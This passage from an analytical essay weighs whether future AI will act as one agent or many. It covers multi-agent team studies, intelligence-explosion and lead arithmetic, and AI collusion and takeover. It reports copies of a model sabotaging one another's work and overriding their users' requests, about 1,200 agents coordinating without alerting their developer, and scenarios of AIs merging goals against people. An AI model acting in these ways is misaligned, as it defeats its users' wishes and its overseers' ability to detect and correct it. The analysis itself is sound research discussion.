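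*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly but critical reply, objects that leading scientific journals tend to promote the AI industry's story of a coming collective superintelligence.

Evans and colleagues also report that something like a society can exist inside one model. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning often resembled a conversation in which different voices proposed ideas, questioned them and settled disagreements. The researchers amplified this conversation and found that it helped cause the models' better performance on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, and the conversational behavior increased when developers rewarded models only for correct answers.

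This finding makes it harder to say whether a system is one or many. The voices have different roles, like the proposers and critics in Drexler's footbridge example, but they share weights and a written record and produce a single answer, so from outside the model is one system. The finding suggests that argument improves reasoning, but also that developers may need fewer separate systems, since one model can apparently supply its own critics.

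### The theoretical case for specialists

In *Position*, a conference paper that presents agent systems as a path to AGI, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that a team of agents should beat a single model. A single model has to minimize its average error over all tasks, and they call the resulting compromise the "average trap".

Suppose, for example, that a model has one adjustable number, θ, and that its error is 4θ² on one task and (θ − 10)² on another. Two specialist models, one with θ = 0 and the other with θ = 10, would make no errors on their respective tasks. If a single model must do both tasks and they are weighted equally, its total error is lowest at θ = 2, where the two errors are 16 and 64. This value is closer to the first task's optimum because error on that task rises faster as θ moves away from its optimum.

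Liao and colleagues then compare how quickly the two designs learn. If a problem has D dimensions (roughly, the number of features that can vary independently), a single model's error after N training examples shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D). If the problem consists of K separate tasks, each with at most d dimensions, a system that sends every input to the right specialist has an error of roughly K × N^(−1/d). With a trillion examples, D = 20, K = 10 and d = 4, and ignoring constants, the single model's error is about 0.25 and the specialist system's is 0.01.

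The result depends on two assumptions that favor the team: the single model learns nothing about how the tasks divide, and the team's router makes almost no mistakes. But a large network can read a description of the task and adjust its behavior to it, and the Google translation network described earlier learned to send sentence fragments to its own internal experts. If the team's router sent a quarter of requests to a specialist with an error of 1, the team would lose its advantage. The derivation also leaves out what tasks have in common, although shared language and knowledge seem to be a large part of why general models replaced so many specialized ones. It shows that specialists can outperform a general model when tasks are separate and easy to tell apart.

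### Teams against single agents

The most careful comparison so far is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, either alone or in one of four types of team, for a total of 260 combinations. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them. Centralized teams had an orchestrator, decentralized teams debated until they reached a consensus, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

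| Task | Best type of team, compared with one agent | Worst type of team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks were much like the report in the DeepMind example. A single agent searched the news and then the filings, covered too little, and scored 35%. A centralized team searched in parallel and scored 63%. The report therefore seems a well-chosen example, although a single agent could do a third of the work alone.

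To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory check to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up computation that the team needed for the task.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. The office tasks are a partial exception, since single agents scored 63% on them and one type of team still did slightly better. If the pattern holds, teams will become less useful for today's tasks as models improve, but people will probably give the models harder tasks. The patchwork hypothesis is about those harder tasks, which a single agent mostly fails.

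The study's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. The software and command-line results come from just 20 problems per combination. The AI models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

A team of AI agents can look better than a single agent when the team is allowed to use more computation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned a search and gave parts of it to agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test of research questions. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies, while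 the single agent searched slowly and failed.

The team of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the team read and wrote nearly four times as much as the single agent. In a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they allow enough tokens to be used on a problem. It also found that upgrading to a better model helped more than doubling the number of tokens the older model could use. Teams were less suited to most programming, because more of its parts depend on one another.

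### Larger teams in 2026

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents their own virtual computers and a shared forum, and asked them to find bugs in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which bugs were real and new. According to a summary by the Chinese news site Huxiu, the coordinated agents found 266 bugs using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million.

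The team therefore seems to have needed a third as many tokens per bug, but about half of the bugs it found were in parts of the software that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per bug. Coordination had more effect on which bugs the agents found than on how many tokens they used per bug. The coordinated agents chose where to look, built tools and began to specialize, and only 12 bugs turned up in both searches.

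Another Anthropic experiment raises more doubt about the patchwork hypothesis, which depends on agents combining what each of them knows. Four agents had to make a decision together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that one agent holding all the evidence was almost always right, whereas for most model families, teams picked the right option only 17–36% of the time. Claude Mythos 5 teams chose correctly in about 85% of runs, so the weakness may not last. Overall, Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as peers.

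Adding agents can also make a team less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams that built web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell until a team had about eight agents, then rose because coordination took up more of the work. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, and the study covered only one kind of job.

Some projects have used far more than eight. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, Conover (2026) reports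 that the company put thousands of agents on the problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours.

### Speed or intelligence

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that results like this will keep growing with the number of agents. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to make harder problems solvable. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the team grows and may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. He also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments it ran grew only 1.6-fold. That comparison is suggestive, but experiments need chips as well as ideas,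 so a shortage of agents may not have been what limited them.

Simple probability supports part of Naam's case. If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent agents have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and with 1,000 agents success is almost certain. If one agent's chance is one in a billion, even a million agents have only a 0.1% chance. Adding agents therefore helps most with problems that are just out of reach for one agent. It also helps more when a correct answer is easy to recognize, such as a proof that a computer can check. Agents that share partial results might do better than these figures, and agents that all make the same mistake would do worse.

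The distinction between speed and intelligence is less useful for very large teams. If all 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, they did as much work as one agent would do in about a century. A lone agent that would need until 2126 to find the proof can't solve the problem for practical purposes today. But OpenAI's result doesn't show how much the team's size contributed, because it includes no comparison with 100 agents, or one, running the same model.

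Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and will revise his view as more arrives. The caution is warranted because one of his comparisons extends the trend to a billion agents. He is also writing about copies of today's models, and an introduction to the essay questions how much his argument matters while the underlying models are still improving steadily.

### One owner or many

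*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of group, in which each person had their own agent. The agents had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse than one agent serving everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and teams sometimes stalled as they grew. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget.

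By contrast, Anthropic's team of research agents had one user and one question, and a lead agent assigned the others their tasks. Someone who knew the question could predict much of what the team would do by treating it as a single agent, which is the test Jørgensen and colleagues propose. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem likewise all worked for one company. A team run by one orchestrator for one owner may be a single agent in the sense that matters for the single-agent premise.

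An orchestrator isn't essential for this. On the financial tasks, Kim and colleagues' decentralized teams scored 61%, almost as much as the centralized ones, but they too had one client and one goal. Experiments in which teams did well therefore show that running a model many times can beat running it once. They are much weaker evidence about a network whose agents have different makers and owners, which is one form patchwork AGI could take. The evidence so far on agents working for different people is discouraging, though it comes from simulated everyday tasks rather than markets with prices and contracts.

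A team of AI agents can also be partly one system and partly many. An orchestrator might hire a translation agent from another company and tell it what to translate, but that company could still raise its price, refuse the next job or work for a competitor. If one developer supplies the model, the orchestrator and the computers, no part of the team has that independence, however many agents there are.

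## Would one developer's AI pull far ahead of the rest?

However many agents a developer runs, they threaten everyone else's independence only if that developer is far enough ahead. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, about how likely such a lead is.

### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local takeoff, in which one project's AI would go from unimpressive to more capable than the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. People ordinarily advance technology by building better tools, while their brains stay the same. That changes once someone gives an AI the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms", as Yudkowsky put it in a 2008 post that Lambert (2026) quotes in *Lossy self-improvement*. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where little happened until each splitting atom caused, on average,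 slightly more than one other to split. After that, the reaction grew by itself.

Hanson thought that economies grow through many small improvements, which firms copy from or sell to one another. He thought a capable AI would need a huge stock of knowledge more than a brilliant design, and that no single project could produce all of that knowledge. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly used its tools to build better tools until it overtook the world economy, and asked why anyone should expect it to succeed. He compared it to Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse partly to make its own work more productive. The team's inventions spread to others without the team taking over anything.

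Yudkowsky's view implied that the leader in the 2020s might be a small team with a few deep insights, little revenue before the jump and no close rival. Hanson's implied many firms with comparable systems, heavy spending on data and computers, and a busy trade in components.

So far the decade looks more like Hanson's version. Developers train models on an enormous stock of human writing, and rivals usually match a new model within months. Developers also sold models for years before the models could do much research. But Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and did not expect one general method to teach a system so many skills. The leading companies also keep their best methods secret instead of selling them.

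Yudkowsky's central claim was about what happens once AI does AI research, which is only now beginning. The earlier years of close competition between developers are therefore weak evidence against it.

### When progress speeds itself up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the modern version of Yudkowsky's argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider a world in which AI does all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays the same. Better software would then get more research out of those chips, which would produce better software still. But good ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress.

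The returns parameter, r, measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. After one doubling of effort, the software is 2^r times as efficient, so AI researchers running on it work 2^r times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much effort as the last one, so it takes 2 / 2^r times as long.

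| r | Time for each doubling of research effort, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long |
| 3.6 | 0.16 times as long |

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above one, and more time if r is below one, even with AI doing all the work. If r stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took three months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23 months. Real software must reach some limit before then, so the formula can only describe the early part of an explosion.

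Eth and Davidson compared improvements in various kinds of software with the research effort that went into them, and judged that r is more likely than not to exceed one. In a follow-up model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They also guess how much research would speed up when full automation began and how far today's software is from its limits. They put about a 60% chance on an explosion that compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% on one that compresses more than ten. These are informed guesses, and they leave the question largely open because the range for r includes both values at which progress would slow down and values at which it would explode.

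The main objection is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their thinking. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weight on each input, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labor, and ρ describes how easily labor can stand in for computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* plots an example with K fixed at 1 and ρ at −0.2. Ten times as much labor then makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 10 times as fast. No amount of labor can make it more than 32 times as fast. If ρ were −0.4, the limit would be less than 6 times.

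This objection suggests a limit on an explosion but may not rule one out. More efficient software reduces the computation many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them, and a better researcher may need fewer experiments to learn the same thing. The right value of ρ is hard to know because no laboratory has ever had a thousand times as many researchers with the same computers.

### What a three-month lead is worth

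Two hypothetical developers use the same methods, but one is three months ahead. At month 0, the leader's AI starts to do research ten times faster than people did. The follower reaches the same point three months later and also speeds up tenfold. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace.

| Month | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
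| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

By month 3 the leader is ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace, but the follower will reach the leader's current level in another three months. Someone who says the leader is years ahead and someone who says rivals are close behind could both be describing this situation. A tenfold speed-up would compress roughly ten years of progress into one, which Davidson and Houlden consider possible but unlikely.

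If the speed-up keeps growing, the gap in capability grows too. Suppose the leader works 10 times as fast for the first three months, 20 times for the next three and 40 times for the three after that, and the follower repeats this pattern three months later. The gap grows from 30 to 60 to 120 months of progress at the old pace, though the follower is still three months behind. In the extreme case, the leader goes through the whole explosion before the follower's begins. Once the leader reached the limits of software, it would have little left to discover and the follower would catch up, unless the leader had used those three months to stop it.

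Leaks shrink the gap. If the follower learns each of the leader's new methods one month after the leader invents it, a tenfold speed-up leaves a gap of about 10 months of progress at the old pace, instead of 30. A rival that steals the weights of the leader's best model catches up at once, until the leader trains the next one, but the rival needs enough chips to run it. Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers, but this doesn't help them while the leader keeps its best model private.

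A lasting difference in speed is more dangerous for the follower than a head start. If the leader starts three months ahead and its extra chips always let it do research twice as fast, then after a year it has made 24 months of progress to the follower's 12, and the gap has grown to 15 months. The follower, at its own pace, needs 15 months to get where the leader is now, so the lead has grown in calendar time too. This could happen without an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's formula, ten times the research labor with the same chips makes progress 2.8 times as fast, but ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. Chips matter in two ways because they run both the AI researchers and the experiments.

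### The gaps so far

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag by finding when a public closed model had first matched its score on an index of test results. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

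Raschka's older figures show no steady trend. On their release days, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out in early November. Its lag then grew by a day each day, as every model's does until someone releases a better one.

Other measurements of general ability give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and has an interest in finding a small gap, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

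According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can manage doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long.

The gap is wider in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, puts the lag in cybersecurity at about twice Raschka's figure for general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 sets of tests, finds a lag of roughly 8–10 months on tests with private questions and 4–6 months on public ones. One plausible reason is that developers, on purpose or by accident, train their models on material resembling the public tests. If so, public scores make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

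First place among the leading companies has changed quickly, and none of them had a public lead that its rivals couldn't close within weeks. On October 28 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, while only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's newest model.

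All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that seems three months behind is actually six months behind. A company whose private model was speeding up its research might have reason to delay the release to avoid helping competitors. The public gap could then stay at three months while the real gap grew, and the arithmetic of a lead suggests that this would happen when the real gap mattered most.

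Test scores also don't measure who can afford to run a model at scale. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few can run 100,000 copies of it. Lambert thinks that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, yet still saw two or perhaps three laboratories becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Such an oligopoly would be far from both Hanson's crowded market and one developer outstripping everyone else.

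### Two forecasts of research speed

Whether these gaps will widen depends on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 people and examined employee surveys, figures on staff and computing power, and test results for released and unreleased models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

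The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the tests. Including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4. This drop might mean that Anthropic had sped up more than its rivals, which would matter a good deal for the size of the lead, or only that the result depends on which models one compares. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

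Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

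They reached this forecast in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress linearly gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, even without any further speed-up from automation. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, gives February 2027. The date is later if the cases must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because the acceleration then seems to be growing more slowly than in most of the cases that match November alone.

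Their forecasting record is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. So the group had overestimated AI's general progress and then underestimated its effect on research. They deserve some credit for revising their views in public, but they changed this forecast so much on the basis of one heavily redacted report that they could easily change it back.

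Naam came to a very different conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns to research and a need for exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace.

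In a simplified calculation, feedback of strength 1 is self-sustaining, because each improvement leads to another of the same size. At a strength of 0.2, the upper end of Naam's estimate, an improvement of 100 units leads to a further 20, then 4, then less than 1, and the total levels off at 125. At 0.1 it levels off at about 111. With feedback this weak, AI would make research more productive, but the further gains would soon become negligible.

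METR's findings appeared after Naam's essay and count against his claim that there were no signs of acceleration. They are weaker evidence against his main conclusion, because a large boost that then levels off would also produce a doubling for a while. The next year could help settle his disagreement with the forecasters. Naam is probably right about the feedback if the AI-driven speed-up stays near 1.7 while the models get much better, and probably wrong if it reaches 3 or 4 without a matching increase in chips and staff. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

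The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he notes that discussions of AI safety nearly always center on one. His introduction to Naam's essay had said that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one. He seems right about how capable AI will become, but less so about who will have it. If AI takes fourteen years to get there, a developer three months behind may never notice the difference, but in an explosion those three months could equal years of progress at the slower pace.

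For now, the effect on a lead is modest. At 1.7 times the old pace, three months bring about as much progress as five months did before.

### From capability to power

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers", such as strategic planning, hacking and economic production. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an AI has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards. He argues that superintelligence guarantees supercapabilities, but that these become superpowers only if nobody else has anything comparable.

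He does not rule out a decisive lead. But he objects when people go from "this system could hack almost anything we have today" to "this system could defeat everyone", because the rest of the world may also have such systems by then.

Hacking already offers a small example. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A few years ago, this would have been an extraordinary ability for any one group to have. But anyone can download GLM 5.3, including the people who maintain Firefox, so it doesn't put any one group far ahead of the rest. The model is still dangerous, because attackers may act on a flaw faster than millions of users update their browsers.

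As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that software becomes three times as efficient with each year of progress at the old pace, that the leader owns a tenth of the world's AI chips, and that everyone else is three months behind. To do more AI work than all the others combined, the leader has to get more than nine times as much out of each chip, which takes two years of progress at the old pace. The leader can make that much progress in three months only if research is going eight times as fast as it used to. If research is going 1.7 times as fast, each of the leader's chips does only about 1.6 times as much as a rival's.

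If the leader owned half of the chips, any software lead would be enough. A concentration of chips could therefore have much of the effect that people usually expect from an intelligence explosion. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world pools its efforts as one bloc, which favors the followers.

A developer whose AI did most of the world's AI work still wouldn't control the world. It would have to turn its lead into an advantage that rivals can't counter, and do so before they catch up. Breaking into a rival's data centers might take days. A missile defense good enough to make nuclear weapons useless would take years to build, and a rival three months behind could see the construction, start building its own and finish about three months later. A short lead therefore favors attacks that need little besides software.

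Drexler adds that these outcomes are "potentially subject to choice". A developer that sells access to its best model keeps the capability but gives up much of its advantage over its customers, and rivals can tell from the model's test scores how far ahead the developer is. If it instead uses the model only for its own research, it keeps the advantage, and rivals may not learn that they have fallen behind.

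## Would many AI systems end up acting as one?

A world in which no developer is far ahead will have many AI systems, but it may not have many independent actors. The strongest reply to the services picture is that separate systems could still form a single force. There are four ways this could happen:

- Copies of one model could share a goal.
- AIs with different goals could bargain and agree to serve a combined goal.
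- AIs could coordinate tacitly, by watching one another or by making the same guess.
- AIs with similar training could make the same mistakes without coordinating at all.

Shared goals or a bargain could make many AI systems act as the single agent that the premise assumes. Tacit coordination might unite them for a narrow purpose, such as keeping prices high. Shared mistakes wouldn't create an agent, but they could defeat any safeguard that relies on one AI to catch another's errors.

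### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model have the same weights, but they share a goal only if it doesn't refer to the copy that has it. If the goal of both is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, either can hand its computers to the other without hindering that goal. If each copy's goal is to get a high score for its own attempt, they are rivals, like two runners who both want to win. Different instructions can also give copies conflicting goals.

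Anthropic tested this in its August 2026 study of groups of agents. In each run, three copies of one model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each with instructions to use a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down one another's work. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 still reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

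A common origin did not make the copies one agent, though the newest ones were good at becoming more like one. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. In many of the truces, the copies also asked for a person to step in.

Copies can also misbehave together without sharing a lasting goal. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), argues that when a situation leads one copy to misbehave, others in the same situation are likely to misbehave too. He reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. Anderson would find this explanation less worrying than the alternative, that agents learn to defer because deferring is a generally useful strategy.

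### How two AIs could merge their goals

Suppose two equally strong AIs, P and Q, are competing for a territory with ten units of desert and ten units of ocean. P gets 3 points from each unit of desert and 1 from each unit of ocean, and Q gets the reverse, so the whole territory is worth 40 points to either of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, but the fighting ruins half of it, so each can expect 10 points on average. Splitting both the desert and the ocean evenly would give each of them 20.

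They could do better by building a joint successor that maximizes the sum of their points. It would give P the desert and Q the ocean, and each would get 30. If P had the stronger bargaining position, the successor could give more weight to P's points. The division would stay the same unless P had more than three quarters of the total weight, in which case P would get the ocean too.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties agree about the probabilities, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. An AI that followed such a policy would have one utility function, so it would count as a single agent even though it came from two.

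Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that the theorem fails when the parties have different beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, whatever its color. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet.

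A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Once it sees the cake, the color makes no difference to anyone's utility, so with equal weights it cuts every cake in half. To carry out the bet, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it later observes. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Alice then gets the whole cake, since that requires only a weight above two thirds.

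Two AIs that merged on these terms would create an agent whose priorities shifted toward whichever AI had predicted better. After three surprises like the red cake, all in P's favor, P's weight would be 729 times Q's. Both might accept this in advance, because each expects to be right. But Q would later have good reason to back out, so they would need a way to enforce the deal. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and know which policy they are adopting, which may be difficult for AIs with reason to deceive each other.

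### Deals that leave people out

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people could not take part in deals between superintelligences. One of his reasons is that people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't check whether it would keep its word. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

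Some people hope to set such AIs against each other. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes the idea that AIs whose goals conflict with ours probably also have goals that conflict with one another's. The example of P and Q suggests that this might not help, since they gained more from merging than from an even split because they wanted different things.

Yudkowsky's claim is a prediction, and it would be false for some possible groups of twenty superintelligences, such as a group in which one member cared about people. People might also get a share if they still controlled something the AIs needed, such as power stations or chip factories, but only until the AIs could replace them.

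The problem of reading code matters less in repeated trades, where each side can see whether the other has delivered. It is much more serious in a single, irreversible deal, such as the one between the two AIs in *AI 2027*, because the weaker party could do nothing if the stronger one broke its word.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler thinks that people can readily prevent AI systems from colluding. His 2019 report lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

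| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The others can succeed anyway | The whole scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Decisions | Repeated, and everyone can see them | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge | All the systems know the circumstances | Systems lack much of the relevant information |

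Drexler argues that good engineering already favors the conditions in the right-hand column. As in the footbridge example, developers get better answers by using several proposers and critics, which don't need to remember earlier problems or have information from outside their task. Any one critic could expose a deceptive answer. If ten critics each have an independent 20% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 89%. He concludes that adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system more trustworthy.

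Drexler also considers a worst case in which the systems can't communicate. Each superintelligence works out that others like it must exist, reasons that they will all reach the same decision, and decides to collude. He replies that a system clever enough to do this would also work out that there are systems unlike itself, including ones whose job is to catch it, and would therefore recognize that collusion was risky. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates the problem as finding conditions in which collusion is a losing strategy even for the most self-interested AI.

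This argument is strong for the case Drexler describes, a set of question-answering systems whose designers control what each one knows and remembers. Yudkowsky is talking about superintelligences that are free to make deals. Both could be right, in which case the disagreement is about which kind of system developers will build. Many agents now keep notes, work for weeks and can see what others have done, which brings them closer to the left-hand column. A setup with only two systems, such as a debate in which each criticizes the other, also lacks the protection of large numbers.

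Drexler's argument depends on some AI systems defecting. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a scheme, the chance that none would report it is about six in a million. Yet Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately organized themselves, and none alerted the company. The agents all came from one developer, so they lacked the diversity Drexler asks for, but the case shows that having many agents gives little protection when they are alike.

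### Why a united power might split

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that even a power with no rivals would struggle to stay united. Any large organization gives different jobs to different parts, and each part develops its own interests, as armies, intelligence agencies and industries do within a state. An outside threat can keep the parts together, but an AI that had taken over the world would no longer face one. Its data centers in the eastern and western United States might end up in an armed dispute. The fight between Anthropic's three copies was a smaller conflict of this kind.

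The essay also argues that mathematical proof is unlikely to prevent such disputes. Two AIs might avoid them if each could read the other's code and prove that it would cooperate, but results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a system can prove about itself. According to Palladium, Yudkowsky's institute spent twenty years looking for designs with provably stable goals, and failed.

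These are good reasons to doubt that any power could stay perfectly united forever, but they don't rule out a looser unity. The incompleteness theorems don't show that two programs can never verify a particular promise, and companies with feuding departments can still outcompete others. Comparisons with states may also be misleading, because an AI system might be able to replace a disloyal part with an earlier copy, while a ruler can't do that with a general.

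An alliance of AI systems against people would also have to last only until it had won, and a later split among the winners would do little to help the people they had defeated. The essay's argument therefore weakens the claim of lasting control much more than the fear of a takeover.

### Coordination without an agreement

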